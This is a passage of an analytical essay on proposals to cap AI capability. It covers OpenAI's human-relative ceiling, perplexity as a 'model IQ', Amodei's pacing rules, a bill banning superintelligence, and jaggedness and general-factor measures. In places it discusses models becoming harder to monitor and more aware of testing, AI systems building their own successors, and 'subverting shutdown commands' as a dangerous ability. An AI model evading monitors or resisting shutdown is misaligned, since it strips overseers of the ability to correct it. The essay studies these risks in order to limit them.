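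General skill also transfers between fields. When OpenAI first warned about Astra, it reported significant advances in both programming and cybersecurity. Someone who understands software well enough to repair its flaws can usually find them too. The problem is similar in biology, where Anthropic treats even Haiku 5.5, its small, fast and inexpensive model, as having reached CB-1.

Testing against a threshold can detect a dangerous ability even if the model gained it through training in something else, but preventing the ability is harder. If getting better at programming inevitably makes a model better at cyberattacks, a developer who wants to keep it below the Critical level may have to make it worse at programming, which very few customers want. OpenAI avoids this loss by restricting access and leaving the ability in place.

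Another objection is that complex harm requires several abilities at once. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that planning a biological attack takes reasoning and coding as well as knowledge of the subject. An AI might therefore look safe when each ability is tested separately, then become dangerous after modest improvements in all of them.

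Simple arithmetic illustrates how suddenly this could happen. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in the UK institute's simulation, and a model succeeds at each step independently with probability *p*. Its chance of completing the attack is then *p*³², which is about 19% if *p* is 95%, close to what GPT-5.5 achieved, and about 52% if *p* is 98%. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, and models can often retry, but a gain of three percentage points per step, which would look minor on a test of single skills, could more than double the number of completed attacks.

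The best answer is to test whether an AI can do the whole task, and developers already do some of this. OpenAI's second condition for the Critical level covers a whole attack, and CB-2 covers the whole development of a weapon. Gaps in an AI's abilities can also make it safer. Morris and colleagues argue that a very uneven AI may depend on people to do what it can't, which would make it less likely to escape human control than an AI with fewer weaknesses. This protection lasts only until the weak abilities improve, and it doesn't stop a human criminal who can supply what the AI lacks.

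Morris and colleagues also point out that current safety frameworks focus on detecting peaks in dangerous abilities. They describe a model's general competence as a floor from which its special strengths rise. A higher floor makes new peaks more likely, because a generally competent model is a better starting point for developing a specialised skill. A developer who watches only a few dangerous abilities could miss the warning given by a rise in general competence.

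A model's general level is also an imperfect guide to its particular abilities. Haiku 5.5 is less capable overall than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, yet Anthropic found that it beat both at predicting certain properties of RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions in some viruses. This strength was not very alarming, because the model struggled to use its predictions to design anything.

Morris and colleagues therefore recommend tracking both a model's strongest and weakest abilities, and propose an index of how uneven its abilities are. Developers would keep their limits on particular abilities and use general ability as an early warning. They would still need to measure general ability, a difficulty that limiting particular abilities was supposed to avoid.

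## The proposal for a ceiling relative to people

OpenAI put general ability at the centre of a new proposal on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. They want all the leading developers to share two principles:

- There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people.
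- Before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds, a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman adds that the limits could rise as people gain confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grow. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI chose this focus because its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

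OpenAI gives no figure for any of the limits and doesn't say who would enforce them. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot". In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment on OpenAI's statement, the education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair for a ceiling that has no number and that developers can raise later. But the requirement to prove safeguards would be a real limit if somebody other than the developer judged the proof.

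### How this differs from a genius-level cap

The forum post proposed keeping AI weak enough for people to defeat. Altman and Brockman accept that AI will be smarter than people and ask how much smarter it should be allowed to get. Their approach gives up the main protection of a genius-level cap, since people would be much less likely to defeat an AI far above that level. People would instead have to notice problems early, which is why monitorability matters so much to the proposal.

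In another way, OpenAI's limit is stricter. A genius-level cap guards against an AI with bad aims, so developers could drop it once they knew how to give an AI good ones. OpenAI would keep a limit even then, because it thinks even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control. Altman's reason is that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

A well-meaning AI might recommend policies to a finance ministry for reasons that no economist can follow. The officials could accept or refuse the advice, but they couldn't judge it. If the AI were nearly always right, they would probably stop refusing. After a few years it would be running the economy in practice, even though it had never disobeyed anyone.

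One could object that the limit would add nothing if an AI were perfectly aligned. If people want to stay in charge, an AI that shared their goals would explain itself in terms they understood, or hold back when it couldn't. I think the best answer is that nobody could confirm that the alignment was perfect, especially in a system too advanced to understand. People might also care about governing themselves, even when something else would govern them better.

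Letting the ceiling rise with human abilities creates a different problem. If *H* is human ability and *g* is the gap that society will tolerate, the ceiling is *H* + *g*. Altman's post leaves open whether *H* includes what people can do with AI tools. If it doesn't, *H* will change slowly, but if it does, every better AI makes its users more capable and so raises the ceiling for the next one.

### How perplexity works

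To enforce any such limit, developers need a measure of how smart a model is. OpenAI's main candidate is perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of "model IQ" and would use alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its score depends on the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. For a passage of *N* tokens,

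perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(each token given those before it))

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, and exp(1.39) is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. The average inside the brackets is called the loss, or log-perplexity. Lower values of both loss and perplexity are better. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.39, and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.69.

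Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of data, in a stage called pretraining. They then draw out its abilities with other methods, such as further training on particular tasks. Pachocki thinks new and surprising abilities come mainly from pretraining, and OpenAI has tracked that stage for years by measuring perplexity on data kept out of the training set.

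He published some of the results. The two middle columns below convert his figures, assuming they are natural logarithms. The "typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
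| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

An improvement from 37% to 47% can correspond to the difference between a chatbot and a research mathematician because the advantage multiplies with each token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the later model gives the actual text about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does (exp(0.23 × 100)).

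Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay below it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He expects the main current methods of auditing alignment to work less well as models improve, and models to become more aware of when somebody is testing them. He also thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

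Unlike a list of dangerous abilities, a cap on a general measure can restrict a model even if nobody has thought of its most dangerous skill. It also has an advantage over the compute limits Aguirre proposes. A better algorithm lets a developer do more within a fixed compute limit, but if it improves pretraining, it also lowers the model's perplexity. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

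### What perplexity leaves out

The scores depend on the data used for training and testing. Pachocki's figures measure how well each model predicts OpenAI's internal codebase, which outsiders do not have. He chose it because OpenAI relies on those numbers most, but he says predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. Other developers use different test data and different mixtures of training data. He hopes developers can find a fair way to compare models if they all agree to be open about their results.

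They also divide text into tokens differently. If a model's total loss on a passage is 900, its average loss per token is 0.90 if the passage is split into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 if it is split into 900, even though the model predicted the text equally well. Developers could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but differences in the choice of data are harder to fix. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of this kind between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, which thezvi doubts but thinks is possible.

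A more serious weakness is that a model can become much more capable while its perplexity stays the same. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason at length drastically increases its capabilities without changing its perplexity. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over part of that period, OpenAI's models more than doubled their score on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. A ceiling set slightly below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 could therefore have permitted GPT-5.2. It would also have given developers a reason to shift effort toward methods that the ceiling did not cover.

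Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, either. It can't be zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. A model that improves from 0.70 to 0.65 has closed half of the remaining gap if the floor is 0.60, but only an eighth if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki expects small improvements in loss to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so regulators would need smaller steps but wouldn't know when to start using them.

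Perplexity is also a very poor guide to which capabilities a model has, because it averages over every token in the test. Suppose that 1% of the tokens come from computer security code, and a new model cuts its loss on those from 1.5 to 0.5. That would be an enormous improvement at predicting security code, but it would lower the overall loss by only 0.01. If the model also got slightly worse at everything else, the average might not change. Researchers also can't tell from the score whether a given level of prediction brings skill at chemistry, persuasion or planning. Pachocki admits that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which values, and he doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70.

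Finally, OpenAI wants to limit how much smarter than people an AI becomes, but the formula includes only a model and a text, so a loss of 0.70 does not show how the model compares with a human genius. To make that comparison, somebody would have to test models and people on the same tasks, which brings back the problem of choosing the tasks. Perplexity may still be a sensible alarm, which is a more modest use than the word "IQ" suggests. A developer could agree to stop and run many more tests whenever the loss falls by a certain amount, without claiming to know how the model compares with a human.

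### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a different plan on the same day. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The sequel is an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposes five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

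- Companies would have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, would test and audit the models. Authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society.
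- Companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees.
- When a new model was much more capable than the last, its developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
- Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without safety and security to match.

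The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Suppose one generation of AI takes six months to build the next, that one takes three months, and so on, with each step taking half as long as the one before. In theory, an unlimited number of generations would fit into a year. With a 60-day wait between steps, no more than about six would fit, and with a 90-day wait, about four. People would have time to study each model before it helped to build another. However, the rule would not prevent a single very large jump, because it limits the number of steps and not their size.

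Amodei's plan mostly limits the pace of AI development. Its last principle does limit capability, but only until the safeguards catch up, like the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI already set for themselves. Under these rules, an AI could eventually become far more intelligent than any human if it got there slowly and its developer kept passing the tests. The main differences from OpenAI's thresholds are that Amodei wants a law backed by an agency, and that OpenAI thinks society should also decide how far above people it wants AI to go.

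thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the call for audited risk reports but doubts that the rules would have teeth. A company that wanted to could write a report that met the letter of the law and revealed little. thezvi claims that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate one that it uses in earnest. The same post says that companies have not given their embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

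### The pauses of 2026

Both companies had already held back some work voluntarily. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it calls a "real competitive cost". It complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wants to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the improvements were not good enough by January. According to Mynavi News, the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research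 projects are continuing. Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period of its own, which is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require and would allow up to 26 steps a year.

These pauses slowed the companies without stopping them. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, notes that both kept releasing frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was a year earlier. If that is right, then even if a six-week delay stopped all progress, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

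### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. On 23 September 2026, they unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit anyone in the United States from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

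How strict the ban would be depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors have described in two ways. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", or one capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives a broader definition from a summary of the bill, which covers any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so.

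Under the broader wording, the ban would cover the genius-level AI that the forum post's author wanted to build, because such an AI would match humans at many things. It might also cover some existing models, depending on which humans and which tasks a court chose. The press release's wording is more lenient, but to apply "most domains", someone would still have to list and count the domains. A model slightly better than people at 51 of 100 domains would be illegal, even though one that was superhuman at 49 would be legal.

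The clause about destroying or disempowering humanity avoids this problem because it defines the AI by the harm it could do. An AI that was clumsy and ignorant of art could still fall under it. But developers would need to know what a model could do before they finished training it. Otherwise, they might discover that they had broken the law only after building something that nobody could safely destroy.

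The bill has some support inside the industry. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely result of the current path is an existential catastrophe. The same report gave the bill long odds in a Congress controlled by Republicans. Democrats will take control in January 2027, so its chances may improve, but President Trump could still veto it. The day before the sponsors unveiled it, he told the United Nations that "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. (He seems to have meant AI in general, which he had just decided to rename "super intelligence".)

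### When holding back helps

A delay is only useful if people do something with the time. In his 2025 essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists "capability restraint" as one of three things a civilisation needs to handle AI well, along with progress on safety and the ability to judge how risky the next step is. These depend on each other. A company won't know when to stop if it can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and it will face the same danger when it starts again if it did no safety research in the meantime. By this standard, Anthropic's decision to move staff to safety work matters at least as much as the six weeks.

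Competition also makes it harder for a company to hold back. According to WPXI, Amodei believes American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a domestic rival. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead, which is why both Altman and Amodei want rules that bind everyone.

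Common rules also have critics. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei would give a regulator the power to switch off AI projects without explaining who would keep the regulator honest. He also thinks that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules and shutting out newcomers. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small company that builds products would be exempt. But the exemption doesn't help a newcomer that wants to catch up with the leading companies, which are now proposing the rules.

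Competition between countries is harder to regulate. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres. American companies would then have time to be more careful. This makes sense for delays of a few months, and a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead he describes.

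Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks much longer delays are necessary. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

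A central question in the dispute is therefore how long it would take to learn to align a superintelligence. If it would take a year, export controls and a modest slowdown might be enough. If it would take ten, no country could plausibly have a long enough lead, and neither a pause by one company nor an American law would be enough alone. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. His answer would show how much of his opposition comes from fear of China and how much from his belief that developers can already build AI safely.

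## How uneven AI abilities are, and whether one number can sum them up

A single limit on an AI's intelligence makes sense only if one number can describe the AI reasonably well. Researchers who compare AI models with people find that the models' abilities are very uneven, which is evidence against this. But when models are compared with one another, a model that scores higher on one test usually scores higher on most others too, which suggests that one number could work. Both findings are well supported, so the case for a single limit depends largely on whether the limit compares AI with people or with other AI models.

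### The jaggedness index

Jaggedness is how far a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human pattern. Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure it. They start by converting a model's score on each task into human standard deviations. If *x* is the model's score, *μ* the human average and *σ* the human standard deviation, then

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

They then clip the results at a limit *C*, for which they use 3 as an example. Any score above +3 counts as +3, and any score below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the *N* clipped scores:

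J = √[(1/N) × Σ(clipped z − mean of the clipped z's)²]

A *J* of 0 means that the AI is better than people, or worse, by the same amount at every task. It doesn't show by how much or in which direction, so an AI that is much better than people at everything and one that is much worse can both score 0.

Morris and colleagues give an example with two tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, human contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its *z* is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5, or +1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8. The model scored 41%, so its *z* is −1.02. Gemini 3 Pro, its successor, did better on both tests.

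| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

By this measure, the newer model is both more capable and less jagged, because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics. But two tasks are weak evidence, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the scores. If Gemini 3 Pro scored −3 on a third task, its *J* would rise from 0.91 to 2.19.

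The mathematics score also compares the models with experts, whereas the visual score compares them with a more ordinary group. Compared with average adults, both models would probably reach the +3 limit in mathematics, and their *J* would be about 2.0 and 1.3.

Some of the apparent smoothing may come from the tests' maximum scores. A perfect score on AIME counts as only +2.50, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 as only +1.57. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already within two points of the maximum in mathematics, so its successor had little room to improve there but plenty in visual reasoning. Any model with full marks on both tests gets a *J* of 0.47, however far it surpasses people.

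### What clipping hides

Morris and colleagues have good reasons to clip the scores. Without a limit, one very large machine strength could dominate the index, and a task that no human can do could produce an infinite score. They suggest tying the limit to something meaningful, such as the 99th percentile of people (+2.3) or the 99.9th (+3.1). Clipping is sensible for telling users roughly how uneven a product is, but much less so for enforcing a cap, because it cuts off the superhuman scores.

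The invented AI used earlier to compare three readings of the cap had scores of +6, +5, +1, 0 and −2. Clipping changes these to +3, +3, +1, 0 and −2, which lowers *J* from 3.03 to 1.90. If the first two scores rose to +20, *J* would still be 1.90. The table adds a weaker and a stronger version of the same AI, with all five scores lowered or raised by 2.

| Version | Scores | J without clipping | J clipped at 3 |
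|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | +4, +3, −1, −2, −4 | 3.03 | 2.53 |
| As built | +6, +5, +1, 0, −2 | 3.03 | 1.90 |
| Stronger | +8, +7, +3, +2, 0 | 3.03 | 1.17 |

The weaker version has the highest clipped index, even though none of its abilities is above the genius line of +4, while the strongest version looks the smoothest. A regulator who rewarded developers for a low *J* would encourage them to build more powerful AI, because the index is zero once every ability passes +3.

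Removing the clip would stop this but would not make *J* a cap. All three versions have the same unclipped value, although one is within the genius line and the others are well past it. A cap on every ability depends on the highest *z*, which appears in the full profile but not in a summary of its spread. Morris and colleagues treat the index as a companion to the profile and warn that a system can be human-level on average and still have a very inhuman profile.

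### Where models are strong and weak

The definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues supplies one such profile, with each ability marked out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
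| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, and 19 of them came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Three abilities did not improve. The standard deviation of the marks rose from 2.7 to 3.1, so the profile became more uneven as the total doubled, the opposite of what happened in the Gemini example. That example used human standard deviations rather than marks out of 10, so the two results don't strictly conflict. GPT-5 was also uneven within single abilities. In hearing, for example, it earned full marks for transcribing speech but none for keeping a rhythm or judging which of two notes is higher.

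These were still the latest official scores in August 2026, when the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed no model newer than GPT-5, which was by then well behind the leading models. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proposed their own ten-part scheme in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). They recommend testing each mental faculty on tasks held back from developers, so that a high score can't come from training on the answers.

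Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to make up for a weakness. A model that can't store new memories can reread a very long record of its earlier work each time it starts, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. They regard these workarounds as brittle and warn against mistaking them for real breadth of ability. But even a brittle workaround may be enough to let an AI do something dangerous. An AI that has no long-term memory but keeps good notes might still carry out a plan lasting several days, so its supervisors would be wrong to feel reassured by its score of zero on the memory test.

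Intelligence tests designed for adults have produced even stranger profiles. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in the top 0.1% of people for working memory and the bottom 0.1% for reasoning about pictures. That model is old, but some weaknesses of this kind have lasted. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for a range of AI systems. The strongest included language, factual memory and social understanding. The weakest included planning and object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, which people acquire as babies.

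Persuasion is a more worrying strength. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from UK AISI and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Trazzi and Yampolskiy expected an AI held to human limits to be no better than a human at persuading people to lift those limits. If these results hold up, AI passed human experts at persuasion while still weak at things most children can do.

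Scores on other tests are harder to compare with human performance. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the limits of specialist knowledge. *AI is failing ‘Humanity's Last Exam’* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) gives examples that include translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and counting the tendons that a particular hummingbird bone supports. Riemer and Peter wrote in January that AI was failing the exam, but any one person would fail it too. A model that answered half the questions would still get a failing mark, yet it would know more of this material than any human does.

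OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench, which covers whole workflows with many steps, Astra scored only 41.4%. These skills are clearly incomplete, but we can't tell from the percentages alone whether an office worker would do better.

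### When a gap depends on the test

ARC-AGI-3 was the clearest recent example of a test that people pass and models fail. It puts an AI in an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the AI has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all the games. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

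By September, Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software set-up and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". Business Standard explains that the standard set-up deletes the model's reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. The adapter lets Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next. With it, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels.

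The choice can greatly change a profile. Suppose people average 99% on this test, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Astra's *z* would be about −36 in the standard set-up and +0.9 with the adapter. Clipping would raise the first figure to −3, but the same model would still be either far below the human average or slightly above it, depending on the set-up.

Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that the higher score relied on specialised software that rival developers can't use. That is a fair complaint about a contest between companies, but the higher score is the relevant one for a safety limit, which has to account for what the AI can do when somebody gives it good tools. ARC Prize adds that even a perfect score wouldn't prove Astra is an AGI, since closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out much of the real world's complexity.

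### The evidence for one general ability

Unevenness is less obvious when researchers compare models with one another. Epoch AI calculated how closely models' rankings on one test match their rankings on another. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. A model that is good at mathematics therefore tends to be good at programming and general knowledge too.

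This resembles *g*, the common factor in human test scores, and researchers use similar statistics to look for an AI version. One common method puts every test on the same scale and finds the weighted total that best separates the models. The share of all the variation in scores that this total captures shows how much one number can summarise. The share would be 20% for five unrelated tests and 100% for five tests that ranked and spaced the models identically. For human test scores, it is typically 40–60%.

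Several studies have applied these methods to language models, with different results. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) finds three factors, which it interprets as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) finds one strong general factor and a much weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also support a single factor.

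| Study | Models | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 33%, 31% and 17% for three factors |
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 65.6% on 12 tests |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 75% on 10 tests |
| Krakauer | 19 | 90% on 5 tests |

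The three-factor result is less of an exception than it looks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated with both of the other factors, at 0.43 and 0.51. Comprehension also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so larger models tended to comprehend better.

Part of the general factor reflects when models were released. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so a sample that covers several years will show high correlations even between unrelated skills. Epoch AI makes this point about its own figures. Krakauer tried to correct for it by estimating how well a model should do given its release date and analysing only the differences from that estimate. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still very high by human standards.

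The tests may also be too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75% figure partly as a warning that many popular tests measure the same thing. Nearly all of them consist of questions that a computer can mark, and developers work hard to improve their models' performance on those questions. A set of tests that included folding laundry and keeping a rhythm might produce a weaker factor.

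Epoch AI has built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on this common factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how the method "stitches" tests together. Each model has a capability *C*, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

Epoch AI rates models' capability and tests' difficulty on the same scale, so a model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the method can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 at about 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at about 162.

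### Why both findings can be true

A general factor describes differences between models, while jaggedness describes the difference between a model and people. To see how they fit together, write a model's score on an ability as

score = a + b × G

Here *G* is the model's general capability, *b* is how much the ability improves as *G* rises, and *a* is how good models are at that ability to begin with, measured against people. *a* is high for language and low for object permanence. The statistical studies start by subtracting the average score on each test, which removes *a*. But differences in *a* are a large part of what makes an AI's profile unlike a human's.

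Each new version of the invented AI is exactly 2 points better than the last at all five abilities, so a single factor explains 100% of the variation between the three versions. All three are still far better at finding software flaws than at handling objects, and each has an unclipped *J* of 3.03.

Real models appear to follow this pattern loosely. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* reports that the systems it examined mostly shared the same strong and weak abilities but differed in overall level, with the two Gemini 3 models at a higher overall level than the others.

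AI abilities can remain very uneven even when the odds of a correct answer rise by the same factor on every question. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares six Gemini models on a set of cognitive tests. Overall, the odds of a correct answer were about 52 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The gains were uneven, but even if the odds had risen 52-fold on every question, accuracy would have reached 98% on a question the older model got right half the time and only 34% on one it got right 1% of the time.

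The studies also don't capture abilities that no model has. If every model scores zero on a test, there are no differences to explain, so the test drops out of the analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. In a study of those two models, this shared weakness would not have affected the general factor, even though Hendrycks and colleagues consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

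For the same reason, nobody can simply mark "human genius" on the ECI. The index rates a test's difficulty by how models perform on it, and people find different things difficult. A brilliant person would score far below today's models on Humanity's Last Exam, because they would know the answers in only a few fields. But even an ordinary person would have scored far above every model on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026. The same person would therefore need a different position on the index for each test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) accordingly treats the ECI as a way to compare models with each other, not as a measure of absolute capability.

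Human *g* doesn't have this problem because people are the standard, so an average person is average at everything by definition. A high *g* suggests that someone is above average at most things, whereas a high ECI suggests only that an AI is better than other AIs at most of them.

### When the profile changes shape

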